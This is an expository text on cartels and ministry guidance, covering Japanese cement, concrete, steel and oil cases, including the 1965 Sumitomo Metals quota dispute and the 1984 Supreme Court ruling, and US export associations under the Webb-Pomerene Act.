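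To see which plants firms scrapped, the researchers compared changes in each plant's capacity with its productivity the year before. Firms normally cut capacity at their less productive plants, and the study found no statistically significant change in this pattern during either round. But the estimates are imprecise. When the researchers measured productivity by output per worker, the usual relationship almost disappeared in the first round, falling from 0.030 to 0.003, but the margin of error was too wide to show whether the change was real. The drop was smaller with their other two measures.

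The test of consumer harm is weaker than it looks. Since the researchers could not observe production costs, they calculated markups from a model in which each firm chooses its output while taking its rivals' output as given. In that model,

(P − c)/P = s/|α|

where P is the price, c the cost of producing one more ton, s the firm's share of regional output, and α the percentage change in demand when the price rises by 1 percent. Because the study treats α as constant, a firm's estimated markup changes only if its market share does. If all the firms raised their prices together and kept the same shares, the calculation would show no increase in markups. The researchers also tried versions in which the firms colluded throughout the period, but these too assume a fixed degree of collusion.

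The price data are more direct evidence. The national cement price rose noticeably during the three recession cartels but did not obviously rise during the capacity program. This supports the study's conclusion, although a strong yen and growing imports could have kept prices down after the first round. The program may also have kept inefficient companies in business, which the study did not test.

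A similar arrangement in Hawaii was worse for customers. After the September 2001 attacks, the US government temporarily let Aloha and Hawaiian Airlines coordinate their capacity. Okazaki and colleagues cite a study which found that fares stayed high for two and a half years after the exemption ended, until a new competitor arrived.

### Ready-mixed concrete cooperatives

Japan still lets ready-mixed concrete producers form cartels under an exemption for small-business cooperatives. A cooperative sets a common price and divides orders among its members, usually at weekly or biweekly meetings. It is not allowed to stop builders from buying from non-members. *The Impact of Cartels on Productivity* (Imahie, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) studies 34 local markets on the northern island of Hokkaido.

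Members usually report how much they produce, and many cooperatives install equipment at the plants to track shipments. This makes it hard for a plant to exceed its quota unnoticed. But cooperatives cannot write enforceable penalties into their contracts, so they usually settle violations by negotiation. Compliance then depends mainly on how much members value the cartel's future. Consistent with this, Imahie and colleagues note that these cartels are more likely to collapse when future demand is lower.

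From 1993 to 2004, cooperatives answered an industry yearbook's annual question about how well their joint sales were working. About 83 percent of the answers for these markets were "functioning" or "mostly functioning". The researchers counted a change from one of these answers to a worse one as a collapse, and had usable data on eight collapses.

After a cartel collapsed, plant productivity rose by 14 to 19 percent compared with markets where the cartel survived or had not yet collapsed. Almost all of the improvement came from changes within plants, not from efficient plants taking business from inefficient ones, and it was larger at plants that had been less productive. This suggests that managers had tolerated waste while the cartel protected them from competition.

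Part of the increase may have occurred only because the plants were busier. When the researchers adjusted for capacity use, the three estimates fell to between 6 and 9 percent, and only one was even marginally significant. The adjustment may also remove some real improvement, since a more productive plant makes more concrete with the same equipment. Five of the eight collapses happened in 1999, so other changes in those markets that year could have affected the result.

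If cartels make plants less efficient, productivity should also fall when one forms. Imahie and colleagues found no significant change after cartels formed in 14 markets, but they compared these with only three markets that had no working cartel during those years. They suggest that managers react quickly to a sudden return of competition but relax only gradually under a new cartel, because they are unsure it will last.

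## Sumitomo Metals and the 1965 steel production cut

In November 1965 Sumitomo Metals, one of Japan's six big steelmakers, publicly refused to keep to its quota under a production cut requested by MITI. MITI threatened to restrict the company's imports of coking coal. The request had no legal force, and MITI held its power over coal imports for a different purpose. The two sides settled in January 1966, but scholars still disagree about who won.

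### How the steelmakers set their quotas

An index in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (Johnson 1982) shows that Japanese iron and steel production grew by about 24 percent in 1964 but by less than 3 percent in 1965. The six largest producers made 73 percent of the country's crude steel. They already met regularly to discuss new capacity, and early in 1965 they also began discussing output cuts.

Accounts differ on whose idea the cut was. The legal scholar Frank Upham wrote that in June MITI asked the industry's federation to organize a cartel immediately. In *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*, Miwa and Ramseyer (2002) reconstructed the dispute from newspapers of the time and concluded that the firms took their plan to MITI. In Upham's own chronology, an industry committee had already decided by 26 May that output had to fall, which partly supports their conclusion.

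A private agreement among the steelmakers could have led to prosecution, and a formal recession cartel would have been legal but not binding. The steelmakers hoped that MITI's endorsement would protect them from prosecution and hold each firm to the cut.

On 12 July the six presidents adopted limits that held each firm's production from July to September to 90 percent of its rate from October 1964 to March 1965. At the big firms' request, MITI then persuaded reluctant smaller producers to take part, according to *行政指導における政策メカニズムの分析* (Matsui 1985), a study of how recommended cuts worked.

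The previous steel cut had begun in much the same way. In June 1962 sales managers from ten companies agreed on a 20 percent reduction, and within a week MITI had cleared it with the JFTC and sent it to 96 firms as a ministry instruction. When Kobe Steel objected to a deeper cut that autumn, MITI and the other nine companies persuaded it to agree.

### Why Sumitomo objected

Quotas based on past output are hardest on fast-growing firms, and Sumitomo was growing faster than any of its large rivals. It had once depended on other companies for pig iron, the blast-furnace product that was the main raw material for its steel. *戦後鉄鋼業の発展と企業家活動* (Hamada, 2014), a study of two steel executives, describes how Hosai Hyuga, Sumitomo's president from 1962, led the company to start making its own pig iron. The table gives each company's share of Japanese crude steel output, in percent.

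| | 1960 | 1965 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yawata and Fuji (merged in 1970) | 38.4 | 36.2 | 35.0 |
| Nippon Kokan | 10.1 | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| Kawasaki | 8.9 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| Sumitomo | 5.8 | 10.1 | 12.0 |
| Kobe | 6.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| All others | 30.4 | 27.1 | 21.3 |

The choice of base period made this worse. In April 1965 Sumitomo started its third blast furnace at Wakayama, with nearly three times the capacity of the first. The base period had ended in March, so the quota did not reflect the new furnace. Kawasaki had started an even larger one that March and could have made a similar complaint, but it stayed in the agreement.

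Sumitomo also objected that the quotas covered all crude steel, including steel for export, since it sold more abroad than its rivals did. It supported a cartel for the domestic market but wanted exports left out. If it had cut exports, Sumitomo would have lost foreign customers without doing much to support prices in Japan. The demand was not unusual, since MITI's recommended cuts in staple fiber and cotton yarn included a separate allowance for exports.

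Hyuga also accused the two largest companies of taking more than their fair share. He said Fuji had obtained extra quota in the name of Tokai Steel, a company it had helped found. He thought market shares should change with each firm's efforts and that fixing them would discourage investment. His toughest opponent was Fuji's president, Shigeo Nagano, who had also tried to slow a growing rival in the 1950s, when he opposed Kawasaki's plans for a new steelworks.

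### The refusal and the coal threat

Sumitomo accepted its first quota as an emergency measure and kept negotiating through the summer. By mid-November the other firms had not given way, and Sumitomo announced it would follow its own production plan, about 10 percent above its quota. On 19 November Shigeru Sahashi, MITI's most senior career official, said the ministry would limit the company's imports of coking coal. Sumitomo replied that it would sue if MITI punished it.

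Steelmakers turn coking coal into coke, which blast furnaces need to make iron. By 1963 Japan had removed restrictions on 92 percent of its imports by volume, up from 44 percent in 1960, but it still restricted coal. Miwa and Ramseyer attribute this to the governing party's dependence on votes from mining villages. MITI could therefore punish a steelmaker through an import control that protected Japanese coal mines.

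MITI's threat to limit Sumitomo's coal was weaker than it looked, because the company had two months' supply in reserve. If MITI had allowed it enough coal for its quota, the reserve would have covered the extra 10 percent for about twenty months. To exhaust the reserve in six months, MITI would have had to cut supplies to about a third below what Sumitomo planned to use. The company also said it could import pig iron, which was no longer restricted, instead of making its own.

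This arithmetic shows that a mild cut in coal would have failed, since the output limits ended nine months after the threat. MITI may still have had some power over the company, because a complete ban would have used up the reserve in two months, and replacing so much iron with imports might have been expensive.

Researchers disagree about whether MITI carried out the threat. Miwa and Ramseyer cite newspaper reports from November and December that MITI gave Sumitomo all the coal it needed for its quota. In *産業政策論の争点*, a reply to their wider argument about Japanese industrial policy, Asada (2005) says that MITI did reduce the company's coal allocation, but gives no amount or date. Both accounts could be right if MITI supplied enough coal for the quota but less than Sumitomo wanted.

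The other steelmakers also put pressure on Sumitomo. Upham wrote that they treated it as a "pariah", and that in December its president visited the heads of the major companies to promise future cooperation. These companies had set the quotas and wanted MITI to enforce them, so the dispute was at least as much between steelmakers as between Sumitomo and MITI.

### The settlement

In early December, MITI began to give way, saying it would consider leaving exports out of the quotas. The two sides reached a final agreement in mid-January 1966, less than two months after Sumitomo's refusal.

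Sumitomo had exceeded its October-to-December quota by 88,000 tons. The industry ignored the 55,000 tons that the company had exported and deducted the other 33,000 tons from Sumitomo's quota for January to March. The citric acid cartel had a similar rule for members that sold too much.

According to Upham, Sumitomo also won a wider choice of base periods for the following year's quotas. He considered this a minor concession, partly because the limits did not last much longer. But it addressed the complaint about fast-growing firms, because a later base period could include output from the new furnace.

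The limits were supposed to last through September 1966. By August demand had recovered and Sumitomo wanted to end them, but its rivals refused. On 25 August a newspaper quoted Sumitomo's president as saying "we have no intention of complying" if the industry continued the cuts into October. MITI lifted the limits at the end of August.

### Why detection was not the problem

Sumitomo announced its violation, so nobody had to uncover it. The company would have had trouble hiding the extra steel anyway, because six companies made most of the country's output in a small number of very large furnaces. By 12 January, a newspaper had reported how far Sumitomo had exceeded a quota that had expired less than two weeks before. Exports pass through customs, so the exempt tonnage was also fairly easy to check.

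The industry had set up closer monitoring during the 1962 cut. The ten big steelmakers asked for a committee to check that firms had sealed their idle open-hearth furnaces, and MITI ordered the sealing four days later. By 1973 MITI was collecting reports on how much oxygen each steelmaker blew into its converters, which are furnaces that use oxygen to turn iron into steel. Officials could use the reports to check claimed output.

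The chance of detection, p, was therefore close to 1 in the compliance condition used earlier, G ≤ p(F + V). Compliance then depended on whether Sumitomo's gain from producing more (G) was larger than the penalty (F) plus the value of the agreement continuing (V). The new furnace and the export orders made the gain large, and the coal reserve made the penalty less of a deterrent. Better reporting would not have changed the gain or the strength of the deterrent. The settlement reduced the gain from breaking the agreement by letting Sumitomo export outside its quota.

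### Did MITI or Sumitomo win?

In most English-language accounts, MITI won. Miwa and Ramseyer quote several of them, including Johnson's, which concluded that the ministry had held firm and won. Johnson added, however, that Sumitomo's export quota went up. The economists Richard Caves and Masu Uekusa wrote that MITI had limited the company's coal. Yoshikawa concluded that the threat eventually forced Sumitomo to yield, though he dated the dispute to 1975.

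Miwa and Ramseyer argue that Sumitomo won and that later scholars mistook MITI's face-saving statements for the facts. The tonnages mostly support them. Exports were Sumitomo's main demand, and it kept the whole benefit of the 55,000 tons it had sold abroad. If MITI had won outright, the industry would have deducted all 88,000 tons.

But Miwa and Ramseyer go too far in saying that Sumitomo never backed down. It gave back all of its domestic excess and returned to an arrangement it had said it would no longer follow. Sumitomo won the argument over exports, but MITI and the other steelmakers kept the domestic quotas in force for another seven months. The coal threat may have helped bring the company back, even if MITI never carried it out.

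The end of the limits in August 1966 is weaker evidence of Sumitomo's strength. Iron and steel production rose by about 16 percent that year and 29 percent the next, so the cuts were becoming unnecessary whatever Sumitomo did. Still, its rivals wanted to keep the limits, and MITI did not try to make Sumitomo comply.

The company does not seem to have suffered later for its defiance. It started its fourth blast furnace at Wakayama in March 1967 and a fifth in 1969, and its share of crude steel rose to 12.0 percent by 1970. Its share grew more slowly than in the first half of the decade, but a large share is harder to increase, and figures five years apart cannot isolate the effect of one dispute.

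### How much power did MITI have over other firms?

Johnson described company revolts against the government as sensational but infrequent. Their rarity could mean that firms were afraid of MITI, or that MITI usually asked for what most firms wanted. Matsui found that large firms generally decided on the cuts and that MITI's practical job was to get the rest to comply. How the reluctant firms responded is therefore a better test of MITI's power.

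Matsui compared MITI's instructions with actual output in nine industries. He could not do this for crude steel, but the other results suggest that MITI had more success in industries with few producers. In staple fiber, which had 13 firms, monthly output between April 1957 and March 1958 never exceeded MITI's total by more than 3 percent. In white paperboard, which had 107 firms, output was 12 percent above MITI's total in January 1957 and 37 percent above it by July. These figures leave out any production that firms concealed, and weak demand, rather than MITI's instructions, may have kept some output low.

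Accounts also differ on whether MITI had used import controls this way before. Miwa and Ramseyer wrote that, to their knowledge, MITI had never even threatened to use them to enforce an unrelated policy, but Yoshikawa describes such a threat to cotton mills in 1952. A JFTC history that Matsui cites also lists reduced import allocations among the sanctions for several recommended cuts, including those in crude steel. The list does not show how often MITI imposed these sanctions.

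Miwa and Ramseyer respond that MITI had to allocate foreign currency for cotton according to each mill's registered spindles, so it could not simply reward obedient firms. They add that MITI never effectively enforced its ban on unregistered spindles, and that hundreds of tiny firms were producing nearly 15 percent of the industry's output by 1961. This shows that small producers could escape the controls, but it is less clear that a major mill, with registered spindles and a large need for imported cotton, could have ignored MITI as easily.

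Asada accepts part of their case, including that by 1961 the government had stopped rationing foreign currency for imports of pig iron and steel. But he argues that MITI's weakness in the 1960s does not prove it was weak in the 1950s, and that a rule can change behavior without many recorded punishments, as traffic laws do. That is a fair objection to judging MITI only by the penalties it imposed. However, an unused penalty deters only firms that believe it might be used against them, and Sumitomo was willing to take the risk.

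A ministry can also punish a firm later, in a way that is harder to trace. The oil refiner Idemitsu left its trade association in November 1963 because it objected to limits on its output. Miwa and Ramseyer found that MITI negotiated with the company but never threatened it. But Matsui reports that MITI later treated Idemitsu unfavorably when approving new facilities. If other companies expected the same treatment, MITI could have had more influence than its public threats suggest.

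After August 1966, MITI stopped assigning quotas to steelmakers and instead published quarterly demand forecasts. In practice, each company multiplied the forecast total by its usual market share. Output followed the forecasts closely, and more closely as the years passed. Matsui attributes this to the industry becoming more cooperative, especially after Yawata and Fuji merged. Another possible explanation is that the companies helped write the forecasts, since MITI officials exchanged information with the big steelmakers' sales managers at regular meetings.

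## Japan's petroleum cartel prosecutions and the defense of ministry guidance

In February 1974 the JFTC asked prosecutors to bring criminal charges over agreements on output and prices in Japan's oil industry. The industry argued that MITI had known about the agreements and guided them. In 1980 the Tokyo High Court ruled on output and prices in separate cases. It acquitted the defendants in the output case, although it found their quotas illegal, and convicted those in the price case. The Supreme Court upheld most of the convictions in 1984 and explained when ministry guidance can excuse an agreement between competitors.

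### How the refiners came to share out production

MITI was about to lose its power to ration foreign currency for crude oil imports, so it drafted the Petroleum Industry Law, which took effect in July 1962. Companies now needed MITI's permission to build or expand a refinery. MITI published a national supply plan every year, and each refiner filed its own production plan. The minister could recommend changes to a refiner's plan, but the refiner did not have to accept them.

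The supply plan did not divide the national total among the refiners. Officials told parliament that they hoped the companies would settle their shares among themselves. According to the Tokyo High Court's output judgment, the refiners' first draft plans for the six months from October 1962 exceeded the national figure by 25 percent, partly because companies had padded them. MITI then had the Petroleum Association, the industry's trade body, set quotas based on each company's sales, past crude processing and refining capacity.

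The judgment also covers a refiner that resigned from the association in November 1963. The published text omits company names, but the dates match Idemitsu's departure. The court found that the company compromised only after MITI indicated it would make a formal recommendation. This makes it harder to accept Miwa and Ramseyer's view that MITI never threatened the company. Like Matsui, the court found that MITI later treated the company unfavorably over refinery permits.

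MITI set the quotas itself from January 1964 to September 1966, then announced that it was ending them and warned the industry against underground cartels. But the same month, the refiners' draft plans were about 10 percent too high, and a MITI section chief asked the association's leaders to persuade the companies to lower them. Industry representatives worked out quotas and visited the companies one by one, explaining that MITI had asked for this. The quotas lapsed during a 1967 boom in demand, returned in October 1968 and became routine.

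### How the companies agreed on prices

Oil-exporting countries began raising the price of crude in the autumn of 1970. In early 1971 MITI told the Japanese industry to consult it before passing the increases on. It made the companies absorb 10 US cents a barrel and set a maximum price rise for each product.

The companies' sales executives negotiated that year's price rises in a committee of the Petroleum Association, and the JFTC took action against the association. The executives kept meeting, but according to the Supreme Court of Japan, the association's staff no longer attended and nobody took minutes. Two of the 14 wholesalers, both with foreign ties, stopped attending because they feared the JFTC, but the organizer told them what the others had decided.

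According to the trial judgment published by the Courts of Japan, staff from five companies calculated the group's price rise for January 1973. They started with a 924-yen increase in crude costs per kiloliter (1,000 liters) of product. They subtracted 480 yen that earlier price rises had already recovered, added 135 yen for the next crude increase, and subtracted 240 yen for the share that MITI wanted the industry to absorb. This left an average rise of about 340 yen, which the executives spread across products, from 100 yen on the heaviest fuel oil to 1,000 yen on gasoline.

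The oil companies agreed on five rounds of price rises in 1973. The last round came in November, after war broke out in the Middle East, and raised the price of gasoline to 10,000 yen a kiloliter above its June level.

MITI officials approved the proposals before the companies carried them out, and insisted on seeing figures for the whole industry. They delayed the July rise by a month because parliament was in session, and in the autumn they pressed the industry into freezing the price of household kerosene. MITI was thus mostly trying to restrain price increases, though its output policy was partly meant to prevent a glut that would make prices collapse.

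### Why the JFTC turned to prosecutors

The JFTC usually ordered cartel members to end their agreement, but it could not make them reverse their price increases or pay back their gains. In 1973, the oil companies formed new cartels several times after the JFTC told them to stop.

Yoshikawa writes that the JFTC had never sought criminal punishment for a cartel, although the Antimonopoly Act had always allowed it. The chairman, Toshihide Takahashi, said he wanted business and the public to understand that a cartel was a crime. The timing helped him, because prices were rising sharply, detergent and toilet paper had disappeared from supermarkets, and even MITI's vice-minister called the oil industry the "cause of all evils".

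On 5 February 1974 the JFTC formally recommended that the 12 wholesalers end their price agreements, and ten days later it sent its accusations to the prosecutors. The companies accepted the recommendation, but some then sued to annul the resulting decision. According to the judgment published by the Courts of Japan, they argued that they had broken no law and had accepted the recommendation only because of public hostility. The court dismissed the suit.

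### The output case: illegal quotas, but an acquittal

Prosecutors charged the Petroleum Association, its president and the chairman of its supply and demand committee. The charges covered quotas that the committee had set on 31 October 1972 and 9 April 1973, each for six months. The quotas limited the amount of imported crude that 25 refiners could process for most domestic uses. These refiners handled about 97 percent of the crude processed in Japan outside Okinawa.

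MITI had not ordered these quotas, but its officials were closely involved. In the autumn of 1972 the refiners could not agree on how much weight to give refining capacity. A senior official told the committee chairman to settle the matter by 7 October, give capacity more weight and increase the quotas of two small companies by specific amounts. He said the ministry would take over if the industry could not agree. He also warned a representative of the association president's company, which opposed the chairman's plan. The representative then looked for a compromise, partly because an affiliate was waiting for MITI's permission to build a refinery.

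The quotas were not very effective. Refiners sent monthly plans and production figures to both MITI and the association, which deducted any excess from a company's next quota, much as the steelmakers had done with Sumitomo. Even so, the refiners as a group exceeded their limits by 5.5 percent in the first period and 3.4 percent in the second. One group of companies exceeded its limit by 3.06 million kiloliters, or about 23 percent, between April and September 1973, but the association had recorded an excess of only 591,000 kiloliters.

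The court attributed the gap between actual and recorded output to underreporting, which came to light only because prosecutors collected their own figures. As Stigler had warned, some of the companies supplying the data were cheating. But not all of the excess was cheating, because MITI had asked the group with the largest overrun to produce more that summer.

The Tokyo High Court held that the quotas broke the law even though members often exceeded them. Nothing in the Petroleum Industry Law exempted the refiners from the Antimonopoly Act. MITI could ask individual refiners to change their plans, but it could set quotas for the whole industry only if it had no other way to prevent serious disruption of the supply plan. It generally could not have a trade association divide up production, because this almost always led to an agreement among competitors. If the industry needed such an agreement,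 it could apply to the JFTC for a recession cartel.

The judges also rejected the argument that the association was merely acting for MITI. The association had made its own forecast of demand for the winter of 1972–73, a million kiloliters below the ministry's, and was trying to support prices. The risk of overproduction was not serious enough to make the quotas unavoidable.

The court nevertheless acquitted all three defendants because they had good reason to believe the quotas were legal. MITI had openly run similar quotas for years, and in 1964 the minister had publicly urged companies to obey them. The JFTC had done nothing about them, and in 1966 its chairman had told a parliamentary committee that oil was not quite the same as steel, because oil had its own law.

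Some evidence suggested that the defendants knew they were breaking the law. In October 1972 the committee chairman had warned members that the JFTC might start investigating and told them to be careful with documents. He explained at the trial that he had feared a misunderstanding and that MITI had complained about leaks to the press. The judges accepted this explanation, which was a generous reading but plausible given the ministry's record.

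### The price case: convictions and the 1984 test

In the price case, the High Court convicted 12 companies and 14 executives. The executives received prison sentences of four to ten months, all suspended for two years. The companies' fines ranged from 1.5 million to 2.5 million yen and totaled 24.5 million yen. The largest fine equaled the November price increase on just 250 kiloliters of gasoline, although much of that increase covered higher crude costs.

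The defendants appealed, and the Supreme Court of Japan ruled unanimously on 24 February 1984. It first considered whether MITI's guidance had been lawful, since the Petroleum Industry Law did not specifically authorize it. The court held that such guidance is lawful if it meets three conditions:

- circumstances make it necessary;
- the ministry uses methods that society would generally consider appropriate;
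- it does not really conflict with the ultimate purpose of the Antimonopoly Act, which is to protect consumers and promote the healthy, democratic development of the economy.

MITI's price guidance passed this test because crude prices were rising abnormally fast, the ministry was trying to protect consumers, and it had mostly avoided setting prices directly.

The court then held that an agreement between companies that appears to break the Antimonopoly Act is not illegal if the companies made it in order to follow and cooperate with lawful guidance. This was more generous to companies than the High Court's approach in the output case. But the judges had to decide whether the oil companies had really been cooperating with MITI.

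The court recognized that a company could hardly ignore MITI and raise its prices on its own, and that MITI would not consider a proposal without industry-wide figures. It therefore allowed companies to pool their data and agree on the maximum increase to request. But once MITI had approved the maximum, each company had to remain free to decide whether to raise its prices, and by how much.

The executives had gone further by agreeing that, once MITI gave its approval, all the companies would raise their prices to the full permitted amount from a set date. The court relied partly on the fact that head offices told their branches after the meetings to make nearly the same increases at about the same time. In the court's view, MITI had set a limit and the companies had separately agreed to charge the most it allowed, so following guidance was no defense to their agreement.

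The companies' crime was complete once they made an agreement that substantially restricted competition, even though they had no penalties for breaking it and regardless of whether they carried it out. In a separate appeal published by the Courts of Japan, the Petroleum Association argued that MITI's later guidance had replaced the association's February 1971 price decision and restored competition within the ministry's limits. That appeal also failed.

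The price defendants also pointed to the acquittals in the output case and said they too had believed they were acting legally. The Supreme Court replied that the facts were different and that the record showed the defendants knew their agreements were illegal. The contrast is convincing because MITI had long run production quotas openly, whereas the sales executives had stopped keeping minutes after the JFTC acted against their earlier price agreement.

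The court acquitted two companies and one executive. One of the companies was the smallest wholesaler, with about 1.5 percent of the market. It sold all its gasoline to another company at a price tied to an official index, and negotiated most of its other prices with four trading houses. Its price increases often differed from the agreed ones, and its rivals never complained. The judges thought its executive might have attended the meetings only to help prepare the request to MITI. Attendance alone was therefore not enough for a conviction.

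The other company escaped conviction because the legal entity that had taken part in the cartel no longer existed. It had merged into a dormant company to change the face value of its shares. The court still upheld the conviction of the company's executive.

### Consumers won the argument but no damages

Consumers also sued the oil companies. Multinational Monitor (1981) reported that in two of the cases the courts agreed that the companies had formed a cartel but awarded no damages, because OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, could have caused the price increases. The plaintiffs in one case, 98 women from the Japanese Housewives' Federation, appealed. The 343 Tokyo consumers in the other settled in July 1981, when the companies agreed to pay part of their legal fees and donate money for legal assistance. In a judgment published by the Courts of Japan, apparently from one of these suits,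 the court also ordered the consumers to pay the costs.

These results are consistent with the criminal convictions. Prosecutors had to prove an illegal agreement, but consumers had to prove that they would have paid less without it. That was hard because crude prices were rising and the companies had calculated their increases from crude costs. MITI's limits made it harder, since nobody could observe what the companies would have charged without either the limits or the cartel.

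### The 1977 surcharge

The JFTC had started work on a stronger law in 1973, well before the oil verdicts. MITI and business groups fought it for three years. The amendment passed in May 1977, when the ruling party had a narrow majority and could not resist the opposition parties' demands.

The most important change was a surcharge on cartels that fixed prices or affected them by limiting supply. The JFTC had to impose it, even if the cartel had already ended, and did not need a criminal conviction. As Yoshikawa explains, the charge was half of a fixed percentage of the company's sales during the cartel:

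| Type of business | Fixed percentage | Surcharge as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 4% | 2% |
| Retail | 2% | 1% |
| Wholesale | 1% | 0.5% |
| Other | 3% | 1.5% |

A manufacturer with 10 billion yen in sales during a cartel would owe 200 million yen, far more than any of the oil companies' fines. But if the cartel had raised the manufacturer's prices by 5 percent without losing it sales, the manufacturer would have earned about 476 million yen more, so the cartel would have been profitable even if detection were certain.

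The amendment also dealt with price rises that looked coordinated, even without proof of an agreement. In large, concentrated markets, the JFTC could demand an explanation if the leading company and at least one other major producer raised their prices by similar amounts within three months.

Researchers disagree about how effective the new powers were. Takigawa (2002), in *The Prospect of Antitrust Law and Policy in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that the surcharge was crucial to making the ban on cartels effective. The JFTC collected about 0.8 billion yen from 54 companies in fiscal 1989 and 8.5 billion from 719 companies in fiscal 2000. However, Nishioka (2021), in *Trajectory of Competition Policy in a Coordinated Market Economy*, found that the JFTC tended to take fewer formal actions in the ten years after the amendment than in the ten years before. Nishioka doubts that this was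 because the surcharge deterred cartels, since parliament later had to strengthen the penalties several times. Takigawa's figures come from more than a decade after the amendment, so they do not establish its early effects.

### How ministries changed their guidance

Ministries continued to give guidance after the prosecutions, but MITI relied more on published forecasts, as it had begun to do in steel, and on special laws. By the early 1980s, companies had formed 25 cartels under a 1978 law for depressed industries, compared with eight recession cartels under the Antimonopoly Act in the same period.

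Parliament renewed and expanded that law in 1983. MITI could now draw up plans for companies in an industry to sell jointly, merge facilities or divide production. These arrangements were not formally immune from the Antimonopoly Act, but MITI and the JFTC agreed to consult in advance and settle problems between themselves. This reduced the risk that one agency would encourage an agreement and the other would prosecute it, as had happened in the oil industry. Yoshikawa doubted that the JFTC would be an effective check, because business and politicians still favored cartels. A committee of the ruling party was considering repealing the surcharge.

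### Did companies have a rule they could follow?

After 1984 a company's legal position depended on what it had agreed with its competitors:

| Conduct | Legal position |
|---|---|
| A company follows lawful guidance on its own | Legal |
| Companies agree on a maximum price rise to propose to MITI, but each sets its own price | Legal in conditions like those of 1973 |
| Companies agree to raise prices together to the maximum MITI approves | Criminal |
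| A trade association divides production among its members at MITI's request | Generally illegal, according to the High Court |
| Companies limit output under a recession cartel approved by the JFTC | Legal |

This rule was workable for price ceilings. Companies could prepare a joint proposal, leave out any common starting date and make their final pricing decisions separately. But a violation could still be hard to prove. If MITI approves a rise of 800 yen when every company's costs have gone up by 900, they may all raise prices by 800 without agreeing to. The approved maximum is an obvious price to choose, and each company learns what the others want by discussing it with them beforehand.

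The rule was less useful for production quotas, because companies cannot divide a fixed total while each decides independently how much to produce. The acquittals in the output case were final, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the quotas, and it was unclear whether the Court's more generous view of cooperation with guidance extended to them. Refiners also could not safely rely on the excuse that had worked in 1980, because a court had now declared such quotas illegal.

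Companies also had to judge for themselves whether guidance was lawful, with little help from terms like "necessary" and "appropriate". If they misjudged, they faced penalties, even if the ministry had pressed them to cooperate. The safest choice was to get the JFTC's approval before making an agreement.

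## US export associations and certificates of review

A 1982 law lets American exporters get approval in advance. Before that, they had only the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918, which shields groups of exporters from antitrust law within limits that the members must judge for themselves. Congress passed both laws to increase exports, and both are still in force.

### What the 1918 Act protects

In 1916 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then a new competition agency, reported that American exporters had to compete with large combinations abroad. It found that many exporters, especially smaller firms, did not organize in the same way because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. Congress responded with an exemption, which is in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*.

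Any two or more firms may form an export association, provided that it exists only to export goods. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, then does not apply to the association or to agreements it makes in the course of export trade. The association loses this protection if it:

- restrains trade within the United States;
- restrains the exports of an American competitor;
- deliberately raises or lowers American prices for the kind of goods it exports, or substantially reduces competition at home in some other way.

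An export association can start without permission, but within 30 days it must send the FTC a statement of its offices, officers and members, with a copy of its charter or founding contract. It must update these every January. The FTC can also demand information about the association's business and conduct. An association that does not comply loses its exemption and owes $100 for each day of delay. But the routine filings do not include prices, quotas or shipments, so the FTC learns little about what an association does unless it asks.

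If the FTC suspects an export association of a violation, it investigates and recommends changes. If the association ignores them, the FTC refers the case to the attorney general. The Supreme Court ruled in 1945 that the Justice Department could sue an association without waiting for the FTC, so exporters are not guaranteed a warning before a lawsuit.

### The alkali cartel

The 1945 ruling let a suit go ahead against the United States Alkali Export Association, known as Alkasso. Its members made soda ash, caustic soda and sodium bicarbonate, chemicals used to make glass, soap and textiles. From 1924 Alkasso divided foreign markets with the British company that became Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). A 1929 agreement gave Alkasso 22.5 percent of the two countries' combined exports in 1930, rising to 25 percent by 1932. In 1936 the Belgian company Solvay joined them. Solvay took Europe,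 ICI took most of the British Empire, and Alkasso took Canada, Mexico and several other countries. ICI and Alkasso shared markets such as China and Brazil by quota.

In *United States v. United States Alkali Export Ass'n* (1949), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found that Alkasso had openly told the FTC the broad outlines of these agreements. The FTC had suggested that agreements affecting only foreign markets might be legal.

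But Alkasso did not tell the FTC everything. In 1933 ICI sent Alkasso's president a draft in which ICI promised not to increase its shipments to the United States. He struck out this and a matching promise about Europe. The head of ICI's New York subsidiary wrote that the deletions would avoid "embarrassing questions" from the FTC and would not change what the two sides had agreed. At the trial Alkasso's president denied that ICI had ever made such a promise, but the judge trusted the documents.

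Every ton of alkali exported from the United States counted toward Alkasso's quotas, whoever shipped it, so the association tried to stop all exports outside its control. Members' contracts barred American customers from exporting the alkali they bought. Inspectors watched the docks, while ICI and Alkasso's own foreign agents reported unexpected arrivals. Alkasso then circulated blacklists of "bootleggers", whom members refused to supply. It also kept standing orders to buy any uncommitted alkali before an independent exporter could. Until 1941 it controlled well over 90 percent of American alkali exports. Alkasso monitored shipments far more closely through this private system than the FTC did through filings.

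The FTC could change Alkasso's written agreement more easily than its conduct. In 1940 the association deleted a clause that made it the only exporter of its members' products, because the FTC had questioned a similar clause in another industry, but members continued to refuse export orders.

The judge ruled against Alkasso on all these points. In his view, the Act did not let an association divide the world with foreign companies and fix prices with them, even if their agreement excluded the United States. The ban on British imports and the campaign against independent exporters also broke the Act's express limits. The FTC's more lenient view did not help the defendants, because the FTC does not enforce the Sherman Act. Like Japan's oil refiners, the defendants had relied on one agency's tolerance and then faced another agency in court. Congress had created the exemption 31 years earlier,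 but no court had decided what it covered until this case.

### Sandpaper factories and fertilizer for Korea

In 1950 the federal district court in Massachusetts decided *United States v. Minnesota Mining & Mfg. Co.*, a case about an export association that had filed everything the Act required. Nine makers of sandpaper and similar abrasives, which together accounted for more than four-fifths of American exports of these products, had founded the association in May 1929. On the same day they founded a second company, Durex, which later ran factories in Britain, Canada and Germany.

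The association's exports to Britain fell from over $1 million in 1929 to less than $9,000 in 1948, and by then the British factory was selling almost $5.5 million a year. The companies blamed tariffs, currency controls and "Buy British" campaigns, and showed that their British-made goods were much cheaper in Britain than their American ones. The judge answered that the companies had set both prices, so comparing them did not show whether the companies could have exported at a profit. In 1936 and 1937 the British factory had paid dividends of more than 42 percent of its sales, which suggested there was room for a lower price.

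He concluded that exporting was still possible, though less profitable than producing abroad. The companies had restrained American exports by agreeing to supply these markets from jointly owned factories, and the 1918 Act did not protect that agreement. The decision was hard on the companies, since many of the trade barriers were real, but they had to show that the barriers closed the market altogether.

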